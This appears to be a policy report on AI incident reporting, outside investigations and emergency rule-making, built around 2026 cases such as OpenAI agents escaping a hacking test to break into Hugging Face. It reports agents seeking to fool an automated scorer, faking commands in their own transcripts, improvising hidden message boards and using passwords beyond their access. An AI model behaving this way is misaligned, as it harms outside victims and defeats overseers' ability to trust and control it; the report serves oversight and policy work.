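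California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in the report.

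California gives employees some help in court. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees.

An engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work may not be a covered employee. Older whistleblower laws protect that engineer when reporting a violation of the law, but most of the 2026 incidents broke no clear reporting rule. Even covered employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the AI law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, by which the law means a large-scale disaster. An OpenAI employee who saw only an improvised message board in May would have struggled to meet that test. Protecting all staff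 who report a control incident or near miss in good faith would better support early detection.

### Victims, users and models nobody supervises

New York and Illinois will let the public report critical safety incidents, as California already does. In all three states, officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A small office with a backlog could leave the public's reports unread, even though they are most valuable when the developer hasn't reported the incident.

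Developers that sign the EU's code agree to look for outside evidence by monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users, other businesses and third parties a clear way to report incidents. Under such a rule, the hospital's IT staff would at least have somewhere to send their question about the failed login.

They would have nobody to ask if the agent ran on a downloaded open-weight model. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that thresholds based on training computation don't account for agents. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it works in. The hospital's agent could pose a greater risk by those criteria than a much larger model that only answers questions.

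If the hospital has no legal duty to report, officials can't use fines to make it do so. It will only weigh the effort and embarrassment of reporting against whatever it gets in return. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. For the hospital, this could be a ten-minute form that its IT staff can submit without identifying the model's developer. In return, officials could tell the hospital whether others have seen the same fault and how they fixed it.

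## Investigating reports and finding patterns in them

Suppose the hospital's IT staff tell a state office about the supply agent's failed login. An official who sees only that report may find just one badly stored password, but comparing it with similar reports from other hospitals could reveal a hazard in the model. To find such a hazard, the office has to judge how urgent the report is, save the evidence, find the cause and compare the case with others. Then it has to warn other developers and check that someone has repaired the fault.

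### The first day

A report's urgency depends on the harm that could still happen as well as the harm so far. Nobody at the hospital has been hurt, but the agent can still open the old spreadsheet. An official should phone the hospital the same day and suggest deleting the file and limiting the agent's account. The full investigation can then wait until after more serious cases.

The official also has to find the right specialists. Wei and Heim distinguish safety, which protects people from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. A failed administrator login looks like an attack, so a cybersecurity team might search for a human intruder and close the case if it found none. OpenAI similarly first understood the July intrusion primarily as a security issue, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later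 attributed the intrusion to misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways nobody wanted. A report about an agent using a password should therefore go to both safety and security specialists.

Evidence can disappear within weeks. The hospital may overwrite its logs after 30 days, and the developer may delete customers' sessions even sooner. On the day the report arrives, the office should ask both to save their records, before anyone knows whether the report matters.

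Repairs can also destroy evidence. On July 5 OpenAI saved the storage of its compromised server before rebuilding it, which was good practice. But the rebuild cleared the agents' message board, and outside investigators later saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps.

No office can investigate every report in depth. Soon after OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones thoroughly, according to The Decoder. Investigators would mainly try to find out what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. METR wanted independent researchers to do this work or at least review it.

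### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms that METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. The investigators would answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together.

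OpenAI added the seventh question, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed. The question served the company's interests, but the answer was useful. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The agreement excluded most of what an official would need to judge OpenAI's safety practice. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had just called that a central question. They therefore concluded almost nothing about safety practice. The main exception was a remark that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

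CrowdStrike had a broader task but worked as OpenAI's adviser. OpenAI asked it to help confirm what the models had done on both companies' networks and how they had affected others. CrowdStrike also helped identify changes to technology and procedures, and its work went into OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review.

The METR and Redwood investigators got better evidence with each visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators worked out that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI did its own check and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from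 the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent behind each. They found 99 of the 100, so the collection was nearly complete for agents that had posted on the board. It could still have missed agents that never used the board, because the search had selected transcripts that mentioned the board.

The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully faked commands in their own transcripts. They found at least 96 such transcripts among about 1,300, and an earlier search for deception had missed the practice. This finding bears directly on whether California's law required a report, and it might never have come out if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned.

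The inquiry also corrected the first public account of why the agents broke in. In July OpenAI said the models had done it to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be looking more for how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Storing the solutions more securely would therefore not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

These findings are less certain than they would be in a smaller case. The investigators had far too much data to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

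OpenAI cooperated more than it had to, inviting the investigators back twice and letting them question nine of its researchers. METR and Redwood took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Other voluntary investigators will feel the same pressure, however honest they are, because they need the next company to let them in.

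### What a compulsory investigation would add

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents whether or not the airline wants it to. It can subpoena records, and the airline must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the board takes them. The airline and the manufacturer usually help, since they know the aircraft best. The board can't fine anyone or write rules. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to take part because the board lacks these powers and is removed from politics. Companies that take part also get access to information about the accident.

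| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate? | OpenAI | The board, under federal law |
| Who chooses the questions? | OpenAI and the investigators | The board |
| Access to evidence | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | Legal power to demand it |
| Safety practice | Outside the scope | Central, and can include the regulator's own failures |
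| Follow-up | None | The transport department must answer recommendations within 90 days |

Wijk and colleagues published their voluntary inquiry four weeks after agreeing on the questions, whereas a final NTSB report often takes one to two years. In that time, an AI developer could have released several new models. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation, and an AI board would have to do so routinely. The board would also need its own computing budget and a model from a different developer to help read the transcripts.

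CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. After the summer's break-ins, more experts called for a federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that Congress should investigate systemic failures and that its investigation could lead to regulation. Congress can compel companies to give evidence, so it could start sooner than an agency that doesn't exist yet. But a permanent board would be ready for the next incident and could gain experience with each case.

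GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU has no such requirement, so OpenAI's notice to the AI Office did not automatically lead to an outside investigation. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

The Hugging Face inquiry suggests what those rules should cover. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but not for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested this method, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Some activity was missing because the agents' virtual computers had been reset. A retention rule could require a time for every action and a copy of the transcript that agents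 can't reach. It could also require the developer to keep the model, so that investigators can rerun it in a secure facility.

### Finding a signal without a count of users

Most reports will never get an investigation like this, but an office can still look for patterns in them. Drug regulators do this even though they often don't know how many people take a drug. If 20 patients report a rash, the risk could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Regulators therefore compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a rash with the share for all other drugs.

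Here is an invented example for AI, in which an office has received 3,400 reports.

| | Unauthorised access | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other models | c = 30 | d = 2,970 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

[a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)] = (20/400) ÷ (30/3,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5.

So unauthorised access makes up five times as large a share of the reports on model X as of the reports on other models.

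A common screening rule, which British drug regulators published in 2001, flags a combination if it has at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two groups had the same underlying share. In this example, model X would be expected to have about 6 cases but has 20, and chi-squared is about 39. The combination easily meets all three criteria, so someone should read the 20 reports, remove duplicates and look for a common cause.

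The ratio doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose model X and all the other models combined each handled 100 million sessions. Model X had 20 reported cases of unauthorised access and the others had 30, so model X had a lower rate per session. Its ratio is high because its users reported far fewer problems of other kinds.

Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction, because people report what they have just read about. Updates are another problem, because reports on two versions of a model may really be about two different products.

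| What happens | Share for model X | Share for others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 of 400 | 30 of 3,000 | 5 |
| News about model X prompts 40 more reports of unauthorised access by it | 60 of 440 | 30 of 3,000 | 13.6 |
| News about a rival prompts 60 more such reports about other models | 20 of 400 | 90 of 3,060 | 1.7 |
| Old version of model X only | 3 of 300 | 30 of 3,000 | 1 |
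| New version of model X only | 17 of 100 | 30 of 3,000 | 17 |

In the third row, a real signal has dropped below the cut-off although nothing about model X has changed. The last two rows divide the original 400 reports by version and show that the update probably introduced the fault. An office can find this only if each report identifies the version, which the hospital may not know. The developer could display a version number that users can copy into a report.

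A developer that searches its own records can cause a jump in reports, just as a news story can. If Anthropic had reported everything suspicious from its huge transcript search in a single month, its models would have suddenly looked worse than those of companies that had not searched. The office should therefore record how each incident was found, and compare user reports separately from incidents that developers found by searching.

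Screening many combinations also produces false signals. An office that tracks 50 models and 40 kinds of problem has 2,000 ratios to check, and some will pass the threshold by chance. The method works best for frequent, fairly minor reports like the hospital's failed login. An agent's escape from a closed test deserves an investigation the first time it happens, whatever the ratio.

### Estimating the incidents on nobody's list

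The reporting ratio can't show how many incidents are missing from the reports, but an office can estimate this from the overlap between two lists compiled by different people. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see what fraction of the next catch has marks.

Suppose developers list 40 incidents in a year, outsiders such as victims and researchers list 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the developers' 40, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, their 25 must be a quarter of 100. The formula is

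40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100.

The lists contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 45 on neither list. The estimate is rough because only 10 incidents appear on both lists. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 60 to 130 incidents in total.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. Lists that share sources break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 incidents, but the outsiders copy many of theirs from developers' announcements, so that 20 appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 40 × 25 ÷ 20 = 50. The lists now contain 45 different incidents, so the office thinks it is missing 5 when it is missing 55.

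Conspicuous incidents also make the estimate too low. Both lists will include an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but a false tip in a police spam folder may be on neither. Overlooked matches make the estimate too high. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models broke into, which makes it harder to recognise the same incident in a victim's report. If the office overlooked 2 of the 10 matches, its estimate would rise from 100 to 125.

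Much of what outsiders knew in 2026 came from developers' own disclosures, so an estimate for that year would probably be too low. An office could get more independent lists by comparing developers' confidential reports with break-ins that security firms found on victims' networks.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both draw heavily on news coverage, so comparing the two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing would give too low a number.

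Editors at the AI Incident Database group press reports and company statements about the same event into one entry. Their entry on the Hugging Face intrusion links to 12 items and labels the companies' roles as alleged. They inferred the intrusion's date, July 11, from Hugging Face's account. They also add later findings, such as a reconstruction that researchers at Parse published on September 25, which found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. The database also accepts "variants", incidents with the same causes and harms as a known case, even if nobody has reported them elsewhere.

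Investigating reports and finding patterns in them takes time and money. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* described AI incident databases as relying mainly on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and inconsistent donations.

The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically and uses AI to summarize them and classify the events. Each entry records details including the industry, the kind of harm and who was affected. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than a few editors could read, but makes mistakes harder to catch. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, whereas Fischer and Presta argued that it disrupted none. Under the EU's definition, that classification could determine whether a company has to report.

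The monitor has a second entry on the attack, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), which combines it with incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models. Anyone counting entries would count the Hugging Face attack twice, and a hasty reader could conclude that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

Press-based records contain few near misses, because journalists rarely cover events such as a failed login. They also omit incidents like Anthropic's visa applications until the developer recognises and discloses them. The number of articles about an incident mainly reflects how interesting journalists found it, and even extensive coverage may omit the model version, the agent's permissions and the technical cause. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied had reporting systems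 beyond independent databases. They consider the AI databases a good first step, but say they lack support from industry and government and often don't contain the information needed to prevent a repeat.

### Warning other developers and checking repairs

Other developers can use a lesson only if it reaches them before they have the same incident. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog about the weakness that OpenAI's agents had exploited in JFrog's software, so JFrog could repair it for other customers too. But other AI developers needed to know that agents were improvising message boards. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI's models had done this since at least May, and agents at other companies have reportedly done it too. A short warning in May might have prompted those companies to search their own records.

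The sharing agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members would not cover every useful warning. The Future of Life Institute describes it as narrowly limited to risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The hospital agent's search for passwords and the tendency to invent a police tip might not qualify. GovAI wants reporting rules to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry.

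A one-paragraph warning about the hospital's agent could describe the hazard and recommend testing agents with the ordering system down and a decoy password in a spreadsheet. Another developer could run that test the same week, and the warning would reveal almost nothing about how the first developer trains its models.

GovAI also recommends that developers plan fixes for failures and that someone follow up to make sure they carry them out. OpenAI's experience in July shows why the follow-up has to test more than the original weakness. The company's repairs kept its agents off the internet for only about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and closing the first routes had not removed the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

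Deleting the hospital's spreadsheet removes one password but leaves the hazard in the model. The developer could retrain the model and then run 300 varied simulated outages, each with a decoy password in a different place. If the agent never touches a decoy, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in outages like these is below about 1%. The office should keep the case open until it has seen those results. The developer should repeat the test after each update because further training could bring the tendency back.

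## Changing the rules quickly when a hazard appears

Retraining the hospital's supply agent removes the hazard from one model. Another developer could release an agent with the same tendency a month later, unless a rule requires every developer to test for it. A government that wants such a rule can choose among at least eight instruments. Most of the quick ones aren't legally binding, and most binding ones take months or years to put in place. An emergency order is quick and binding, but only if a legislature has already created the power to issue one.

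### Eight instruments compared

The times in this table start from different events and the examples concern different problems, so they are only a rough guide.

| Instrument | AI example | Time | Force | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Italy's privacy regulator restricts ChatGPT, 2023 | 10 days after a data leak | Binding at once | The regulator lifts it |
| Executive directive | US order on model testing, June 2026 | At most 9 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos | Binds agencies; developers may refuse | A new order |
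| Voluntary agreement | White House accord, September 2026 | 80 days after the Hugging Face break-in | None in law | A company withdraws |
| Technical guidance | Federal guidance on control incidents, October 2026 | 97 days after the break-in | None in law | The agencies replace it |
| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models, 2025 | 9 months from the first drafting meeting | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show that it obeys the AI Act | A revised code |
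| Delegated rule-making | US export rule for AI chips and model weights, 2025 | 4 months from publication to announced repeal | Binding | Another rule |
| Scheduled review | California's annual review of SB 53's definitions | Up to a year's wait | Can only recommend changes | Nothing to undo |
| Statute with an expiry date | Utah's AI Policy Act, 2024 | 7 weeks from signature to taking effect | Binding | It lapses unless legislators renew it |

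Italy's response to a ChatGPT data leak is the best example of fast regulatory action. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. OpenAI restored it on April 28 with clearer privacy notices and an age check. The regulator could act this fast because European privacy law had given it the power years earlier. That power would be much less useful against an AI agent that breaks into a network without touching personal data.

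An executive directive needs no new law, but it can't do much more than existing law allows. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House dismissed national security risks from AI for months, then changed course when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. An order followed in June, within nine weeks, but it only invited developers to submit their models. In October the Super Intelligence Force took days to demand immediate disclosure of incidents, but it too set no penalties.

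Under delegated rule-making, a legislature passes a law in general terms and lets an agency write the binding details. A US agency normally has to publish a draft and consider comments first, which often takes a year or more. It can sometimes issue an interim rule and take comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did in January 2025 with its export rule. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. So an agency can quickly correct a bad rule or abandon a good one, and companies that prepared early lose their investment.

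An expiry date makes legislators look at a law again. Utah's act, which requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI, was due to expire after one year, and the legislature later extended it to 2027. But a useful law can lapse while legislators are busy with something else. The federal protections for companies that share signs of cyberattacks are due to run out on December 11. An expiry date can also limit how long one legislature restricts another. A June draft in Congress would have overridden some state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

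A government can combine several instruments. To address the supply agent's password habit, an agency could publish guidance within weeks recommending a decoy-password test. If agents were already damaging patient records, an emergency order could restrict them while officials wrote a binding rule. A scheduled review would then check whether developers still needed the test. An annual review alone is too slow for a new hazard, because the law can change only after the review.

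### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

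The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
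| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Adding dates to the accord took 65 days, and the first deadline falls 173 days after the break-in at Hugging Face. That is slow for an agreement that needed no legislation, though Congress has been slower. The first deadline is also a year earlier than Illinois's compulsory audits, which start in 2028. None of the commitments depends on a model's release, so the safety teams and auditors could examine internal use from the start.

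The promises that are easiest to check matter least. Anyone can confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and release two more models before it gets the first findings. The companies have also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. A Chinese report on the White House meeting with the companies, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), says that the parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor. An auditor needs that definition before deciding what to test.

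The accord also carries no penalties for missing a date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. But a company that sells to the government may not want to be the only one to miss a public deadline. The deadlines don't apply to Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum but didn't sign.

### Three bills in Congress

In late 2026 members of Congress were working on three bills that would give the government binding powers over frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission to release a model.

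| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, from both parties | Sen. Schiff, a Democrat | Rep. Trahan, a Democrat, for the revised version |
| Status in early December | Discussion draft | New Senate bill | Revised version of a bill from July |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
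| Before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |

SAFE goes furthest, because it would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. They could therefore have examined the unreleased research model behind most of the July intrusion. A licence that applies only at release, as MONITOR's seems to, would not have covered that model. SAFE would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders.

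But most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for the time horizon METR measures to double five times at the latest rate. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Only the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. This sequence is sensible, because hiring and training resident evaluators takes time, while an emergency power needs only a few officials. For those 18 months, though, the officials would depend largely on others to alert them to an emergency.

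The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER bill, has shorter deadlines. It gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, licensing rules for verifiers, and criteria for when a changed model or framework needs fresh scrutiny. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment. Under the bill, loss of control is a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have been reportable.

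The July version also barred states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covered. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this ban targeted. The revised bill had dropped the ban by December. Bullock had called FRONTIER's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but considered it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Another reason to keep state laws is that a federal bill that displaces them leaves a gap if federal officials are late with the replacement.

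A testing requirement also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a different proposal, argued that a gate before release "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". CAISI is still small. If it can't keep up with releases, a licensing regime will either delay safe models or approve models that nobody has examined properly. The institute also thought that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This supports SAFE's design if Congress funds it.

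None of the bills is close to becoming law. Congress can start quickly, as it did when the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

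The sponsors of SAFE released their draft text only on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the next Congress.

### Rules that name the trigger and the action

Legislators can save time in an emergency by deciding beforehand what action a given event will trigger. US stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to debate whether the fall is serious. For AI, the trigger could be a test result or a type of incident, and the action could range from a repeat test to a ban on using the model.

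Companies already have rules like this in their safety policies, but those rules often leave room for argument. Anthropic's capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, and OpenAI's "Critical" level depends on how many systems count as "many". A better trigger is a result that two people would read the same way.

Here is an invented example of a rule on hacking ability: "If a model with its safeguards off breaks into an approved test network in at least 3 of 12 attempts, its developer may offer it only to vetted security teams and may run it internally only on computers with no route to the internet. These limits apply until the developer shows that the model's safeguards work."

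The number 3 is a choice between two kinds of mistake. If a model succeeds with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance of fewer than 3 successes in 12 is

(1 − p)^12 + 12p(1 − p)^11 + 66p²(1 − p)^10.

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the rule applies.

| True success rate | Chance that 1 success in 12 triggers the rule | Chance that 3 in 12 trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.02% |
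| 5% | 46% | 2% |
| 25% | 97% | 61% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 98% |

A trigger of 3 successes rarely restricts a weak model but misses a model with a 25% success rate about four times in ten. A trigger of 1 catches nearly all models with a 25% success rate but also restricts almost half of those with a 5% rate. The choice should depend on how severe the resulting action is. One success is enough to justify running another 50 attempts, but taking a model away from most of its customers needs stronger evidence.

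When a remedy places little burden on the developer, the trigger for it can be set far below the level of a national emergency. For example, if the hospital's agent used a decoy password even once in 300 simulated outages, a rule could require the developer to warn its customers and repair the model before the next update.

### From a test result to a restriction

FRONTIER's July text contains no trigger as specific as the 3-in-12 rule, but it contains a procedure that could enforce one. Suppose the Commerce Department has published the rule as one of its methods for assessing risk, and a verifier tests a new model, which breaks in 9 times out of 12. In this timetable, days 5, 7 and 21 are assumptions, and the bill's limits determine the rest.

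| Day | What happens | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier | Test logs and the developer's records |
| 3 at the latest | The verifier refers the case to the Commerce Secretary | Verifier | Its conclusion |
| 5 | The developer gets notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem | Secretary | The referral |
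| 7 | A provisional order restricts the model | Secretary | A preliminary judgement |
| 10 at the latest | Congress gets a copy | Secretary | The basis for the order |
| 21 | The developer asks the Secretary to lift part of the order | Developer | New tests of its safeguards |
| 35 at the latest | The Secretary answers | Secretary | Those tests |
| 52 at the latest | The provisional order lapses, or a final order replaces it | Secretary | A written finding that applies the published method |
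| 142 at the latest | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Secretary | A new finding on current facts |

If the risk is too urgent for notice, the Secretary can issue the provisional order immediately, with a written explanation. The order must describe the dangerous activity, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It can cover development and internal use as well as release. It normally extends to later versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer can't avoid the restrictions by renaming a slightly altered model.

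The company can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and it can also appeal. The Secretary has to justify the order in an expedited hearing. The company can then go to the federal district court in Washington and to the appeals court above it. If it disobeys an order, it faces a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

The department has to finish any hearing and reach a decision before day 52, because a final order can only replace a provisional one that is still in force. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. These limits protect companies from endless temporary bans, but a company could release a dangerous model if the hearing takes too long.

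The procedure's main weakness is its standard of proof. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's success on a test network is evidence of its ability, but the Secretary would still have to connect that ability to a disaster on this scale. The company could argue that real networks have defenders and that its public model has safeguards. To avoid this dispute, Congress would have to state in the law that the test result is enough for a limited restriction.

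Triggers also cover only hazards that someone has anticipated. Nobody would have written a rule in May about agents leaving one another notes on an improvised message board. A government therefore needs a general emergency power as well, with more discretion and a shorter time limit.

### Objections to fast rule-making

Lawmakers who make rules quickly may overreact to a single event. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that six weeks after the July break-in, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was seeking new language in the act on containing AI models. Containment is a reasonable response to that break-in, but it would have done little to stop a model from submitting a false police tip through a website it is allowed to visit. Lawmakers who focus on the latest incident may also write a detailed rule for something that won't happen again.

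The best protection is to match the restriction to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a 45-day ban would cost a developer and its customers $200 million and prevent $1 billion in harm. The ban is worth imposing if the chance of that harm is above 20%. If restricting only hacking tools would cost $20 million and prevent the same harm, the threshold falls to 2%. Narrow, short orders let officials act on weaker evidence, and the evidence is nearly always weak at first. This partly resolves the evidence dilemma that Ziosi and colleagues describe, although nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe as precisely as the example assumes.

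**Industry influence** is a harder problem, because the companies know the most about the technology and have the most to gain from a lenient rule. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. The coalition also called for compulsory independent audits.

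A month later, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill. Politico had obtained the draft, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

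Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. FRONTIER's July text uses the same numerical thresholds as the draft, but FRONTIER's list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had advocated since June. Legislators can reasonably use a company's draft as a source of technical ideas, as long as they know who wrote it and compare it with others.

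Flexible rules give companies more chances to lobby, at every review and every change of guidance. But companies also influence fixed rules when the law is written, and that influence stays in the law. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours the bill's use of licensed verifiers over technical standards fixed in statute. The bill would make verifiers disclose their funding and would revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

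Rules and agreements made quickly can also escape democratic control. The White House's testing framework is still secret, and no legislature voted on the accord. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Secretary could issue an order even if the department's own AI security chief disagreed. Congress would be told within three days, but only final orders, not provisional ones, must be published. The public might therefore not learn for 45 days that the government had halted a model used only inside a company.

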